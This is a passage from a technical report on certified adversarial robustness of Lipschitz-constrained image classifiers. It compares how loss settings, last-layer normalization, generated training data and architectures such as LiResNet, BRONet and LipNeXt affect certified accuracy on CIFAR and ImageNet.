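| 1 | 1.414 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The last column shows the settings that Prach and Lampert used for their main AOL networks. With these settings, an image on the decision boundary gets hardly more weight than one with a certified radius of 108/255. A network trained this way can lower its loss by widening the margins of easy images while misclassifying more of the hard ones, which raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

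### The same AOL network with five settings

Prach and Lampert measured this trade-off by training their smallest AOL network on CIFAR-10 with five offsets. They scaled the temperature in proportion to the offset, so the experiment doesn't isolate the offset's effect. Multiplying both settings by $c$ is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to dividing all scores by $c$ and keeping the original loss, so in effect they varied the Lipschitz constant by a factor of 256. Accuracies are in percent.

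| Offset | Temperature | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt2/16$ | 1/64 | **79.8** | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| $\sqrt2/4$ | 1/16 | 77.4 | **63.0** | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| $\sqrt2$ | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | **55.0** | **47.9** | 22.2 |
| $4\sqrt2$ | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | **30.8** |
| $16\sqrt2$ | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

No row is best in every column. The second and third rows are within half a point of each other in certified accuracy at 36/255, but they differ by 7 points in clean accuracy and 15 points in certified accuracy at 108/255. If a paper reported only the 36/255 column, the two networks would look equally good.

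The best offset for each radius is 1.8 to 4 times the margin that the radius requires. These ratios are rough because each offset in the grid is four times the previous one, but the offset evidently has to be well above the required margin, probably in part because margins are smaller on test images than on training images. The equal-time comparison uses a factor of 2, which is at the low end of this range.

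### Reading the published tables

We can guess from the ablation which differences between published networks come from the loss. The next table lists two rows from the ablation alongside four large networks from the CIFAR-10 results that Lai and colleagues collected or measured.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Small, offset $\sqrt2/4$ | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 |
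| CPL XL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL Small, offset $\sqrt2$ | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large, corrected | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet-L, no logit annealing | 81.0 | 70.2 | 57.1 | 43.0 |

CPL XL scores 16 points lower than AOL Large at 108/255. But the small AOL network with the lower offset has almost exactly the same profile as CPL XL, so changing the loss settings is enough to produce the whole gap. These scores are therefore no evidence that AOL is the better layer at large radii.

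Similarly, BRONet-L beats AOL Large by 9.4 points in clean accuracy and 6.2 at 36/255, but trails it by 6 at 108/255. In the ablation, raising the offset from $\sqrt2/4$ to $\sqrt2$ lowered clean accuracy by 7 points and raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 15. BRONet-L could probably overtake AOL Large at 108/255 if trained for a similar trade-off, although Lai and colleagues report no such run. They list inconsistent results at large radii among their limitations.

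Giving every layer the same offset makes a comparison fair only at the radius the offset was meant for, which was 36/255 in the equal-time comparison. With those settings, the gradient has almost vanished at a radius of 1, so a layer capable of very large margins would gain nothing from that ability.

Even at 36/255, the best offset may differ between layers. Halving all scores has the same effect as doubling the offset and the temperature, so a layer that shrinks its signal trains as if it had a larger offset than a layer that preserves its signal. A fairer test would train each layer with several offsets and compare the curves of clean against certified accuracy. Béthune and colleagues plotted such curves for three losses on CIFAR-10, using one small architecture with 0.4 million parameters. Tuning each loss moved the network along a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

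### Four other losses

The hinge and HKR losses in Béthune and colleagues' plot don't need softmax. The hinge loss, which Li and colleagues used for BCOP, is $\max(0,\,m-M)$, so it is zero for every image whose margin $M$ exceeds $m$. The HKR loss adds a term that keeps rewarding larger margins even beyond $m$. In the two-class notation it is $-yf+\alpha\max(0,\,m-yf)$, and a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on accuracy relative to average margin.

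The other losses in the published tables all modify cross-entropy. Subtracting $u$ from the correct class's score has the same effect as adding $u$ to every other class's score, so GloRo and EMMA are easy to compare with the offset loss.

**GloRo** leaves the existing scores alone and treats its extra class $\bot$, introduced with the Lip-reg layers, as one more rival. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes:

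$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{F_y}}{\sum_j e^{F_j}+e^{F_\bot}}.$$

**EMMA**, the loss of LiResNet, gives each rival its own offset $m_j$:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{F_y}}{e^{F_y}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{F_j+m_j}}.$$

EMMA's offsets change from image to image. Brau and colleagues explain that the loss therefore requires a large radius against the rival class that is close, rather than against all classes equally.

Neither formula has a temperature, but the networks that use them don't have a fixed Lipschitz constant. By the equivalence in *LiST*, raising $L$ in a Lip-reg network has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Offsets therefore can't be compared between these networks and strictly 1-Lipschitz ones. BRONet also has a Lip-reg layer at its input, so its offset of 2 corresponds to a radius that depends on $L$.

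**Certificate regularization** (CR) comes from Singla and colleagues, who subtract a multiple of the certified radius from cross-entropy:

$$\ell=-\log p_y-\gamma\max\!\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt2},\,0\right).$$

The maximum with zero limits the extra term to correctly classified images. Without it, they found, the term penalized misclassified images so heavily that the certificates of the others stayed small. (They give $\gamma$ as 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in others.)

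Lai and colleagues object that the gradient of the CR term jumps when an image becomes correctly classified, and that it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 1, so that a few confident images dominate the batch. They are right about the jump, but only the gradient with respect to the probability grows without limit. The gradient with respect to the margin, which is what reaches the weights, is constant. A more accurate objection is that the term keeps rewarding extra margin at the same rate, however large the margin already is.

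**Logit annealing** is Lai and colleagues' alternative. It takes the offset loss and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the image becomes easy:

$$\ell=-T\,(1-p_y)^{\beta}\log p_y,\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z-\xi\,\mathbf{y}}{T}\right),$$

where $z$ holds the scores and $\mathbf{y}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The settings are $T=0.75$, $\beta=5$ and an offset $\xi$ of 2, or $2\sqrt2$ in LipConvNet because of an oversight in the code. Lai and colleagues justify the factor with a bound showing that a class of functions with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every training image a large margin. Training should therefore stop spending capacity on images that have enough.

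With these settings, however, the factor has little effect. For two classes and the LipConvNet offset, the gradient with respect to the margin is about 1.25 at a margin of 0, 1.27 at 1 and 0.59 at 2. With more classes, the decline would come at a larger margin. Lai and colleagues found no training image with a margin above 2. In their tests on CIFAR-100, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 7 changed certified accuracy by at most 0.24 points at 36/255 and lowered it from 17.2% to 16.1% at 108/255. They report no run with $\beta=0$, which would be the plain offset loss, so much of the gain from logit annealing may come from the offset and temperature.

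### What the newer losses add with the layer fixed

The table gives the change in percentage points when only the loss changes. The number after LipConvNet is its depth. The BRONet rows without logit annealing presumably used EMMA alone, and the rows with logit annealing used both.

| Network and layer | Dataset | Change | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvNet-20, SOC | CIFAR-10 | add CR | −0.7 | +0.9 | +5.1 |
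| LipConvNet-20, SOC | CIFAR-100 | add CR | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| LipConvNet-10, BRO | CIFAR-10 | cross-entropy to annealing | −0.6 | +1.3 | +3.4 |
| LipConvNet-10, BRO | CIFAR-100 | cross-entropy to annealing | +0.1 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| LipConvNet-10, BRO | Tiny ImageNet | cross-entropy to annealing | +1.4 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| BRONet-M | CIFAR-10 | add annealing | +0.7 | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| BRONet-L | CIFAR-10 | add annealing | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
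| BRONet-L | CIFAR-100 | add annealing | +0.7 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| BRONet | Tiny ImageNet | add annealing | +0.7 | +2.1 | +2.0 |

On CIFAR-10, every loss change in the table raises accuracy at some radii and lowers it at others. Certificate regularization enlarges margins but reduces clean accuracy. Across eight depths of the SOC network, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points and raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 4.3 to 5.1 points. Logit annealing has the opposite effect on BRONet-L, raising certified accuracy from 70.2% to 70.6% at 36/255 and lowering it from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255. The 0.4-point gain is no larger than the standard error of a single score, even though Lai and colleagues averaged three runs.

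With more classes, the newer losses look like real improvements, because clean and certified accuracy rise together. This is clearest on Tiny ImageNet. Logit annealing also added 1.3 points to LiResNet at 36/255 on ImageNet. The pattern fits Béthune and colleagues' argument too, since softmax over 200 classes gives the correct class an even smaller probability at the default temperature. The LipConvNet results on CIFAR-10 fit Singla and colleagues' complaint better, because plain cross-entropy left the margins too small.

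Logit annealing gains less over certificate regularization than over plain cross-entropy. Lai and colleagues trained LipConvNets with each of the first two losses and three layer types, and logit annealing's gain over certificate regularization at 36/255 ranged from 0 to 1.1 points. The gain was larger for BRO than for SOC in all six settings where both appear. At 64 channels on CIFAR-100, BRO leads SOC by 0.8 points with certificate regularization and 1.2 with logit annealing, so about a third of the 1.2-point lead depends on the loss. Lai and colleagues tuned the loss settings on a LipConvNet for CIFAR-100, which may have favoured BRO if that network used BRO layers.

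### Last-layer normalization

Last-layer normalization is a widely used change that affects the certificate itself. Older networks kept the weight vectors of the last linear layer, one per class, perpendicular and of length 1. Singla and colleagues argue that this hampers training when there are many classes, because turning one vector forces all the others to turn too. Their method drops the perpendicular requirement and keeps only the length of 1.

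The whole network then need not be 1-Lipschitz, but $g$ still is. The gap between two classes is $(W_y-W_i)^\top g(x)$ plus a constant, so it changes by at most $\|W_y-W_i\|_2$ times the size of the perturbation. The certified radius is

$$\min_{i\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_i(x)}{\|W_y-W_i\|_2}.$$

For perpendicular vectors the denominator is $\sqrt2$, which gives the usual formula, margin/√2. Otherwise it lies between 0 and 2, and the class with the smallest radius need not be the runner-up. Suppose the correct class scores 0.80 and the runner-up 0.45, with a 60-degree angle between their vectors. The denominator is 1, so the radius against the runner-up is 0.35. A third class that scores 0.40 at an angle of 120 degrees has a denominator of 1.73, so the radius against it is 0.23. The usual formula would give 0.247, which is too large.

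On CIFAR-100, normalization matters more than any of the newer losses. It raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 1.7 to 4.7 points across eight depths of the SOC network. In the 20-layer version, certified accuracy rose from 29.3% to 34.8%, with normalization adding 4.1 points, the HouseHolder activation 0.7 and certificate regularization 0.6. Singla and colleagues saw no significant gain from normalization on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

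These three additions, rather than the layer type, account for SOC-20's lead over Cayley Large on CIFAR-100. Lai and colleagues list SOC-20 at 34.8% and Cayley Large at 29.2%, but without the additions SOC-20 is level with Cayley.

### What separates SOC-20 from SOC-20 + CRC

In the CIFAR-10 tables, SOC-20 scores 62.6% at 36/255 and SOC-20 + CRC scores 66.5%. The abbreviation suggests certificate regularization, but SOC-20 already includes that. CRC stands for curvature-based robustness certificate, and Singla's 2022 work on it changed several other things:

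- A small network with one hidden layer replaces the last linear layer. The curvature-based method finds a radius within which no change to its input can alter the prediction. Since the layers before it are 1-Lipschitz, the same radius holds for the image.
- The loss includes adversarial training, applied only to the input of that small network, and a penalty on its curvature.
- A learned 1-Lipschitz pooling function replaces the maximum.
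- An approximation speeds up the gradient computation for SOC.

In Lai and colleagues' table, the CRC network also has 40 million parameters, compared with 27 million for SOC-20. The fairest baseline is the 2022 work's own, which scores 63.3% at 36/255. The faster gradients alone lowered this to 62.1%, and the remaining changes together raised it to 66.5%. That gain is larger than any newer loss achieved with the rest of the network fixed, and none of it comes from a new convolution.

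The same method scored 38.5% on CIFAR-100, but it checked only the ten classes with the highest scores because certifying against all 99 other classes took too much computation. As the last-layer example shows, a lower-scoring class can have a closer decision boundary, so strictly these certificates don't cover the other 90 classes.

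## How much of a reported gain comes from training data

Changing the training data can raise certified accuracy more than changing the layer. When Lai and colleagues trained LiResNet on the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images, it reached 69.8% certified accuracy at 36/255, and adding 4 million generated images raised this to 78.1%. This 8.3-point gain is more than four times the 1.9-point spread between the seven backbones in their layer-swap experiment, all of which were trained with generated images.

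### How generated images enter the training set

A diffusion model learns to create images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used generated images for adversarial training. This method trains a network on images altered to fool it, but provides no certificate. They trained their generative models only on the original training set, so they needed no new photographs. Even random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution improved robustness.

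Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, refined the procedure for LiResNet. They trained a diffusion model, EDM, on each dataset's images and classes so that it could generate images of a requested class, which became the label. Some generated images don't match their label, so they used an ordinary classifier to estimate how probable each label was and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. Each training batch combined 256 real images with 768 generated ones. The filter brings in outside information, because the classifier was first trained on 940 million other images.

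They varied these steps in the 83-million-parameter LiResNet. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at 36/255. IDDPM is an older diffusion model.

| Generator | Filter | Real to generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1:0 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | No | 1:1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| IDDPM | Yes | 1:1 | 75.9 | 47.6 |
| EDM | No | 1:1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
| EDM | Yes | 1:1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
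| EDM | Yes | 1:2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| EDM | Yes | 1:3 | **78.1** | **50.1** |
| EDM | Yes | 0:1 | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Most of the gain comes from using generated images at all. The better generator and the filter together add 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100, where more images have the wrong label. Generated images alone work better than real images alone, although the generator was trained on those real images.

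### The same network with and without generated images

Lai and colleagues trained LiResNet both ways on three datasets. Accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 81.0 → 87.0 | 69.8 → 78.1 | 56.3 → 66.1 | 42.9 → 53.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 53.0 → 61.0 | 40.2 → 48.4 | 28.3 → 36.9 | 19.2 → 26.5 |
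| ImageNet | 2 million | 47.3 → 50.9 | 35.3 → 38.4 | 25.1 → 27.6 | 16.9 → 18.9 |

Clean accuracy and certified accuracy at every radius both rise, whereas changing the loss often raises one and lowers the other.

The model size and the number of epochs stayed the same, but the amount of computation probably increased. On CIFAR, Lai and colleagues added 768 generated images to each batch of 256 real ones and removed weight decay. If an epoch still means one pass over the real images, the network processed four times as many images. On ImageNet, the batch size stayed at 1,024, with half the images generated, and neither run used weight decay.

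The smaller gain on ImageNet is unsurprising because the 2 million generated images are only 1.6 times as many as its about 1.28 million real training images. CIFAR-10 has 80 generated images for every real one.

### Generated images at equal computing cost

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, kept the amount of computation fixed. Every epoch had 50,000 images, 70% of them generated in the runs that used generated data. They trained LipConvNets with LOT layers and small LiResNets for up to three times the usual number of epochs. The table shows results for their largest networks on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. The fourth column gives the best result from 1, 5 or 10 million generated images.

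| Network | Epochs | Real images only | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, 40 layers | 200 | 64.5 | 67.6 | 3.1 |
| LOT, 40 layers | 400 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 4.2 |
| LOT, 40 layers | 600 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 4.7 |
| LiResNet, 18 blocks | 800 | 65.1 | 67.1 | 2.0 |
| LiResNet, 18 blocks | 1,600 | 65.2 | 67.7 | 2.5 |
| LiResNet, 18 blocks | 2,400 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 2.9 |

Tripling the number of epochs added 1.5 points for LOT and 1.1 for LiResNet when training included generated images, but gave no gain without them. The equal-time comparison of seven layers used no generated images. Adding them would probably help the layers that complete the most epochs within the time budget.

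The 69.1% network is also the "LOT + DDPM" entry in the technical appendix's list of CIFAR-10 results. The appendix lists it at 5 million parameters, but this is almost certainly the number of generated images. The network has 40 layers, and a LOT network with only 25 layers is listed at 27 million parameters. The two LOT entries therefore don't show that generated data can make up for a much smaller network.

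Most of LOT's gain from generated data comes from larger margins on images it could already classify. Altstidl and colleagues compared their best LOT networks trained with and without generated data. The one trained with it certified 452 more of the 10,000 test images. Among images that both networks classified correctly, 573 gained a certificate and 221 lost one, which accounts for a net 352 of the 452.

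Using more than 1 million generated images hardly improved certified accuracy, whatever the network size. LOT reached 68.9% with 1 million and 69.0% with 10 million. Training for 600 epochs draws 21 million generated images, which means using each image about 21 times with the smaller set but only about twice with the larger one, so repetition evidently does little harm. In adversarial training, by contrast, Gowal and colleagues gained about 2.5 points by going from 1 million to 100 million images.

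These gains of 3 to 5 points are well below the 8.3 points in Lai and colleagues' comparison. Extra computation may explain part of the difference, but the gain from data also depends on the network. Adding images generated by IDDPM raised the original LiResNet from 66.9% to 70.0% on CIFAR-10, and the 83-million-parameter version, which has eight additional large dense layers, from 69.2% to 75.6%. It would therefore be wrong to add up separate gains for data and network design.

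### What doubling the real training set does

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) measured the effect of the number of real images by training AOL and CPL networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, doubling the number of epochs each time they halved the data. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255, much more than additional computation on the same data did.

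This rate can't hold all the way from 50,000 to 4 million images, because that is more than six doublings, which would add over 30 points and push LiResNet past 100%. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Prach and Lampert found an S-shaped curve that is flat near chance level, rises steadily with the logarithm of the dataset size, and flattens again at high accuracy. LiResNet's gain of 8.3 points corresponds to fewer than two doublings, so by this rough measure the 4 million generated images helped about as much as tripling the real training set would have.

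They also prove that robust classification can require far more data than ordinary classification. Their example has $d-1$ large features, each $+1$ or $-1$, and a hidden rule that assigns a class to every combination of them. One more feature gives the class directly but is tiny. An ordinary classifier can use this feature alone and always be right. An attacker can set it to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the hidden rule, one combination at a time. With $d=17$ there are 65,536 combinations, and 1,000 training examples cover at most about 1.5% of them. On average over all possible rules, no learning method can then exceed 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

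CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained. A robust classifier can't use such small signals and has to rely on larger patterns that are harder to learn from 50,000 images.

### Underfitting and overfitting

More data helps LiResNet although, according to Hu and colleagues, the network lacks the capacity to overfit even CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that generated images are easier to classify on average, since training accuracy rises faster on them. A network trained only on real images uses much of its capacity on outliers and borderline cases. Generated images make these a smaller share of the training set, so the network can widen its margins on the rest.

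Other evidence fits ordinary overfitting better. Altstidl and colleagues measured the gap between clean accuracy on training and test images. Generated data closed most of this gap, and certified accuracy tended to rise more where the gap shrank more. The 2023 preprint of their study, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, reports that networks that started with a larger gap also gained more.

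Prach and Lampert dispute that capacity is the bottleneck. They trained a convolutional CPL network and a dense AOL network for 3,000 epochs with a large offset and no augmentation. Both fitted the CIFAR-10 training set robustly, and the AOL network certified almost every training image even at a radius of 1. Both networks did much worse on test images.

These findings are compatible if underfitting depends on the training recipe. With augmentation and fewer epochs, a network may never fit the hardest images, and some of what it learns from the others may still not generalize to test images. Generated data could help with both problems. Dropping the hardest real images would be one way to test Hu and colleagues' explanation. If they are right, certified accuracy should rise even without generated images.

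Larger networks overfit more visibly. *LipNeXt* reports that beyond a certain size, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. The paper calls this robust overfitting and attributes it to the small dataset. The published CIFAR-10 scores begin to show this at larger radii. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. When trained with generated images, the 256-million-parameter network reached 54.9% at that radius, and doubling its size raised accuracy at every radius.

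The drop at 108/255 alone doesn't prove overfitting, because a lower offset in the loss also raises clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy at large radii. Certified accuracy on the training images would help tell the two apart, since overfitting should raise it.

Altstidl and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting was not an issue in their runs, but they checked whether certified accuracy fell during training, not whether it fell as networks got larger. Certified accuracy after the last epoch was on average less than 0.5 points below its peak. Their LiResNets were also much smaller, with at most 256 channels.

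Ordinary augmentation makes the training set harder to fit without adding new images. Prach and Lampert randomly shift and flip images and blank out a random patch. In one experiment, they kept only the 16 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most. A 1-Lipschitz network reached 97% certified accuracy on this training set without augmentation, but only 64% with it. In the equal-time comparison, all layer types had the same augmentation on a given dataset, so augmentation can't directly explain the differences between them, though it may suit some better than others.

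### Does more data change the order of the layers?

The best evidence that extra training data can change which network ranks higher comes from Altstidl and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, their best LiResNet was 0.7 points ahead of their best LOT network without generated images and 0.9 points behind with them. However, they ran each configuration only once, and they warn that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can shift results by 0.5 to 1 point. On CIFAR-100, LiResNet stayed ahead, but generated images shrank its lead from 3.5 to 2.3 points. LOT gained more than LiResNet on both datasets, but the two networks differ in much more than their layers, so the layer type isn't necessarily the cause.

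Adding generated images can also change which model ranks higher when the models differ in regularization. Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet, which certifies against changes of limited size to each pixel value (l∞ distance). Without generated images, dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the best certified accuracy from 37.4% to 39.7%. With generated images, the version without dropout was slightly ahead, at 41.8% against 41.3%. A layer that acts as a strong regularizer might lose its advantage in the same way.

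When models differ only in layer type, adding generated images to the training data hardly changes their ranking. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, BRO's small lead over Lip-reg barely changed on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the lead went from zero to 0.2 points. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

Layer type still affects certified accuracy when models train on generated data. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet with seven types of dense layer, using generated images and the same convolutions each time. On CIFAR-10, Cholesky and the matrix exponential (the formula behind SOC) both reached 78.1% certified accuracy at 36/255, followed by Cayley at 77.2%, Lip-reg at 77.0%, Sandwich at 76.1%, SLL at 75.6% and AOL at 75.4%. The order also depended on training time, since Lip-reg overtook SLL and Sandwich only after roughly 300 to 600 epochs.

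None of these studies trained more than two of this report's layer types both with and without generated images. Repeating Lai and colleagues' comparison of seven backbones on the original CIFAR images alone would show whether the small differences between layers are partly due to the extra data.

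## Network design, model size and the ImageNet results

No published study appears to compare several layer types on full ImageNet under an equal budget. The ImageNet scores come from three complete networks (LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt) that differ in layer type, loss, size and numerical precision, so the layer's contribution has to be inferred from ablations, which change one component at a time.

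The table gives scores without generated images, in percent. The training times come from *LipNeXt* and are for one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, original | 86M | 5.3 | 45.6 | 35.0 | – |
| LiResNet, rerun by Lai and colleagues | 98M | – | 47.3 | 35.3 | 16.9 |
| BRONet | 86M | 10.5 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |
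| LipNeXt | 1B | 8.9 | 55.9 | 40.3 | – |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 17.8 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – |

With 50,000 validation images, the standard error of a single score is about 0.2 points. The 5.3 minutes for LiResNet is less certain than the other times, because it may come from a smaller network than the one that scored 35.0%. *LipNeXt* lists LiResNet at 51 million parameters, close to the 49 million of the narrower CIFAR version.

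### How LiResNet reached ImageNet

Hu and colleagues were the first to report deterministic certificates on ImageNet. They argued that Cayley, BCOP and SOC networks do not easily fit into memory with 224×224 images. LiResNet reduces the resolution in its first layer, which cuts the image into 14×14-pixel patches and turns each into 588 channels. A patch contains 14·14·3 = 588 values, so this layer does not have to discard any information. It outputs a 16×16 feature map, the same size as in their CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet networks.

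The small feature map also makes the Lipschitz bound quick to compute. Each residual block is equivalent to a single convolution, so power iteration can estimate its norm with one 16×16 test input. One step takes about as much arithmetic as passing one more image forward and backward through the block, which adds little to a batch of 128 images per GPU. Hu and colleagues trained for 400 epochs on eight A100 GPUs. After training, the norms need to be computed only once, and certifying all 50,000 validation images then takes less than a minute.

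The memory problem therefore comes more from the older network designs than from the orthogonal layers. BRONet later used a Fourier-based orthogonal layer on ImageNet in much the same design. The seven backbones that Lai and colleagues swapped in on CIFAR would have a similar feature map to process on ImageNet, so an equal-budget comparison looks feasible, although each epoch has about 25 times as many images.

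### Why LiResNet stopped gaining from depth and width

LiResNet still improves with depth up to about 18 blocks but gains little beyond that. With 256 channels, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose by only 0.3 points between 18 and 30 blocks, and not at all between 30 and 36. On Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy peaked at 30.7% with 24 blocks and fell to 30.4% with 36. Adding width helped more steadily. Going from 64 to 512 channels in a twelve-block network raised certified accuracy from 64.6% to 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.7% to 30.6% on Tiny ImageNet, but multiplied the number of backbone weights by 64.

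In later work, Hu and colleagues suggest that small errors in the bounds accumulate. The network may stretch distances much less than the product of its block norms if different blocks stretch different directions. Training then has to restrain a deep network more than the certificate requires.

To fix this, they added capacity at the end of the network. Their starting point was 70.0% on CIFAR-10, and every run used generated images. Eight dense layers added 3.4 points, and sixteen added 3.7. Orthogonalizing the dense layer in the neck added another 1.1 points, and so did orthogonalizing the eight new layers. Layers that mix information across the whole feature map added at most 0.3.

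The dense layers add more weights than the whole backbone has, but less than 1% to its arithmetic. Eight dense layers of width 2,048 have 34 million weights, and the network uses each one once per image. The twelve convolutions have 28 million weights, but the network applies each one at 256 positions. Orthogonalizing the dense layers does take time. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 32 seconds with Cholesky, 38 with Cayley and 51 with the matrix exponential.

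The dense layers seem to help much less on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues reported 38.3%, 3.3 points above the original LiResNet, but they had also added generated images. Lai and colleagues reran the later design without generated images and got 35.3%, only 0.3 points above the original, so nearly all of the 3.3-point gain probably came from the generated images.

### What BRO contributes to BRONet

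BRONet differs from LiResNet in its loss, pooling and convolutions. Lai and colleagues added these changes one after another on ImageNet. The last row comes from their main results and does not include the new loss.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| + logit annealing loss | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| + norm-preserving pooling | 48.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
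| + BRO layers (BRONet) | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| BRONet without logit annealing | 48.8 | 36.4 | 25.8 | 17.5 |

At 36/255, the loss accounts for 1.3 of the 2.3 points, and pooling and BRO for 0.5 each. Based on the last row, the loss adds 1.2 points when it is added last instead of first, so its contribution hardly depends on the other two changes. At 108/255, it adds 1.8 points when added first and 2.1 when added last, which is most of the total gain of 2.7 either way.

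Lai and colleagues did not swap the order of pooling and BRO, so how much each contributed is less certain. LiResNet shrinks its feature map with a learned convolution that has fewer outputs than inputs, so it must send some directions to zero. The new pooling replaces a group of values with the square root of the sum of their squares, which preserves the group's length. For example, (3, 4) becomes 5. The pooling can shrink the distance between two inputs, since (4, 3) also becomes 5, but it cannot increase it.

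BRO's half-point gain may also come partly from a change in padding. On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues kept the padded border that BRO layers normally crop, because they found that it preserved useful information, and they compensated with a larger stride in the neck. The ablation has no separate row for this change, so BRO's own contribution could be smaller than 0.5 points, in line with its small lead over Lip-reg on CIFAR.

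With generated images, the loss adds 1.0 point at 36/255 and the other changes together add 1.3. The layer alone does not explain BRONet's lead over LiResNet in either setting.

### How LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal

Large image models often use transformers, but their central operation, self-attention, has no Lipschitz bound. It weights its inputs by scores that depend on those same inputs, and Brau and colleagues explain that its derivative can become arbitrarily large. Hu and colleagues tried several bounded substitutes while working on LiResNet. The best substitute reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10, about three points below a LiResNet of the same depth and width. LipNeXt, from January 2026, keeps the stack of identical blocks that makes transformers easy to enlarge but replaces attention with a simpler operation.

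Its weights are square orthogonal matrices, and the optimizer moves directly from one to the next. Let $X$ be the current matrix and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it. An ordinary step to $X-\eta G$ would generally destroy orthogonality. LipNeXt instead computes, up to a constant factor in the step size $\eta$,

$$X\leftarrow X\exp(-\eta S),\qquad S=\tfrac12\left(X^\top G-G^\top X\right).$$

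The matrix $S$ is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal too. For example, if $X=I$, $\eta=0.1$ and the gradient's only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top right corner, the ordinary step gives a matrix with spectral norm 1.05, while the LipNeXt step gives a rotation by 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees.

SOC also uses the matrix exponential, but it applies it to the parameters, which can be large. LipNeXt applies it to the update, which is small because large networks need small learning rates, so a short series is enough. If the Frobenius norm of the update is below 0.05, the program stops after the squared term. It adds a third-order term up to a norm of 0.25 and a fourth-order term up to 1, and computes the full exponential only for larger updates. The extra computation is at most five matrix multiplications per update. (The printed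 pseudocode for the optimizer leaves out the step that makes the update skew-symmetric, which the derivation requires.)

The shortest series always stretches vectors slightly, multiplying their lengths by $\sqrt{1+\theta^4/4}$ for an eigenvalue $i\theta$ of the update. Below the 0.05 threshold, each step adds at most 0.00002% to a vector's length, but this could add up over thousands of steps. The program therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

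LipNeXt also uses Lookahead, a method that regularly moves the weights to halfway between their current and earlier values. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal, so LipNeXt instead sums the updates since the earlier point and applies half of that sum.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

A LipNeXt block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix $R$, then shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. The block then multiplies by $R^\top$ and by another orthogonal matrix $M$, adds a bias and applies the activation. Values shifted off one edge of the feature map reappear at the opposite edge, so the shift only reorders values and preserves the distance between any two inputs.

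*LipNeXt* justifies the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that process each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. This is because the kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several nonzero entries, one could shift a copy so that only its last nonzero entry overlapped with the first nonzero entry of the original. The product of those two entries would not be zero, so the kernel and the copy would not be perpendicular.

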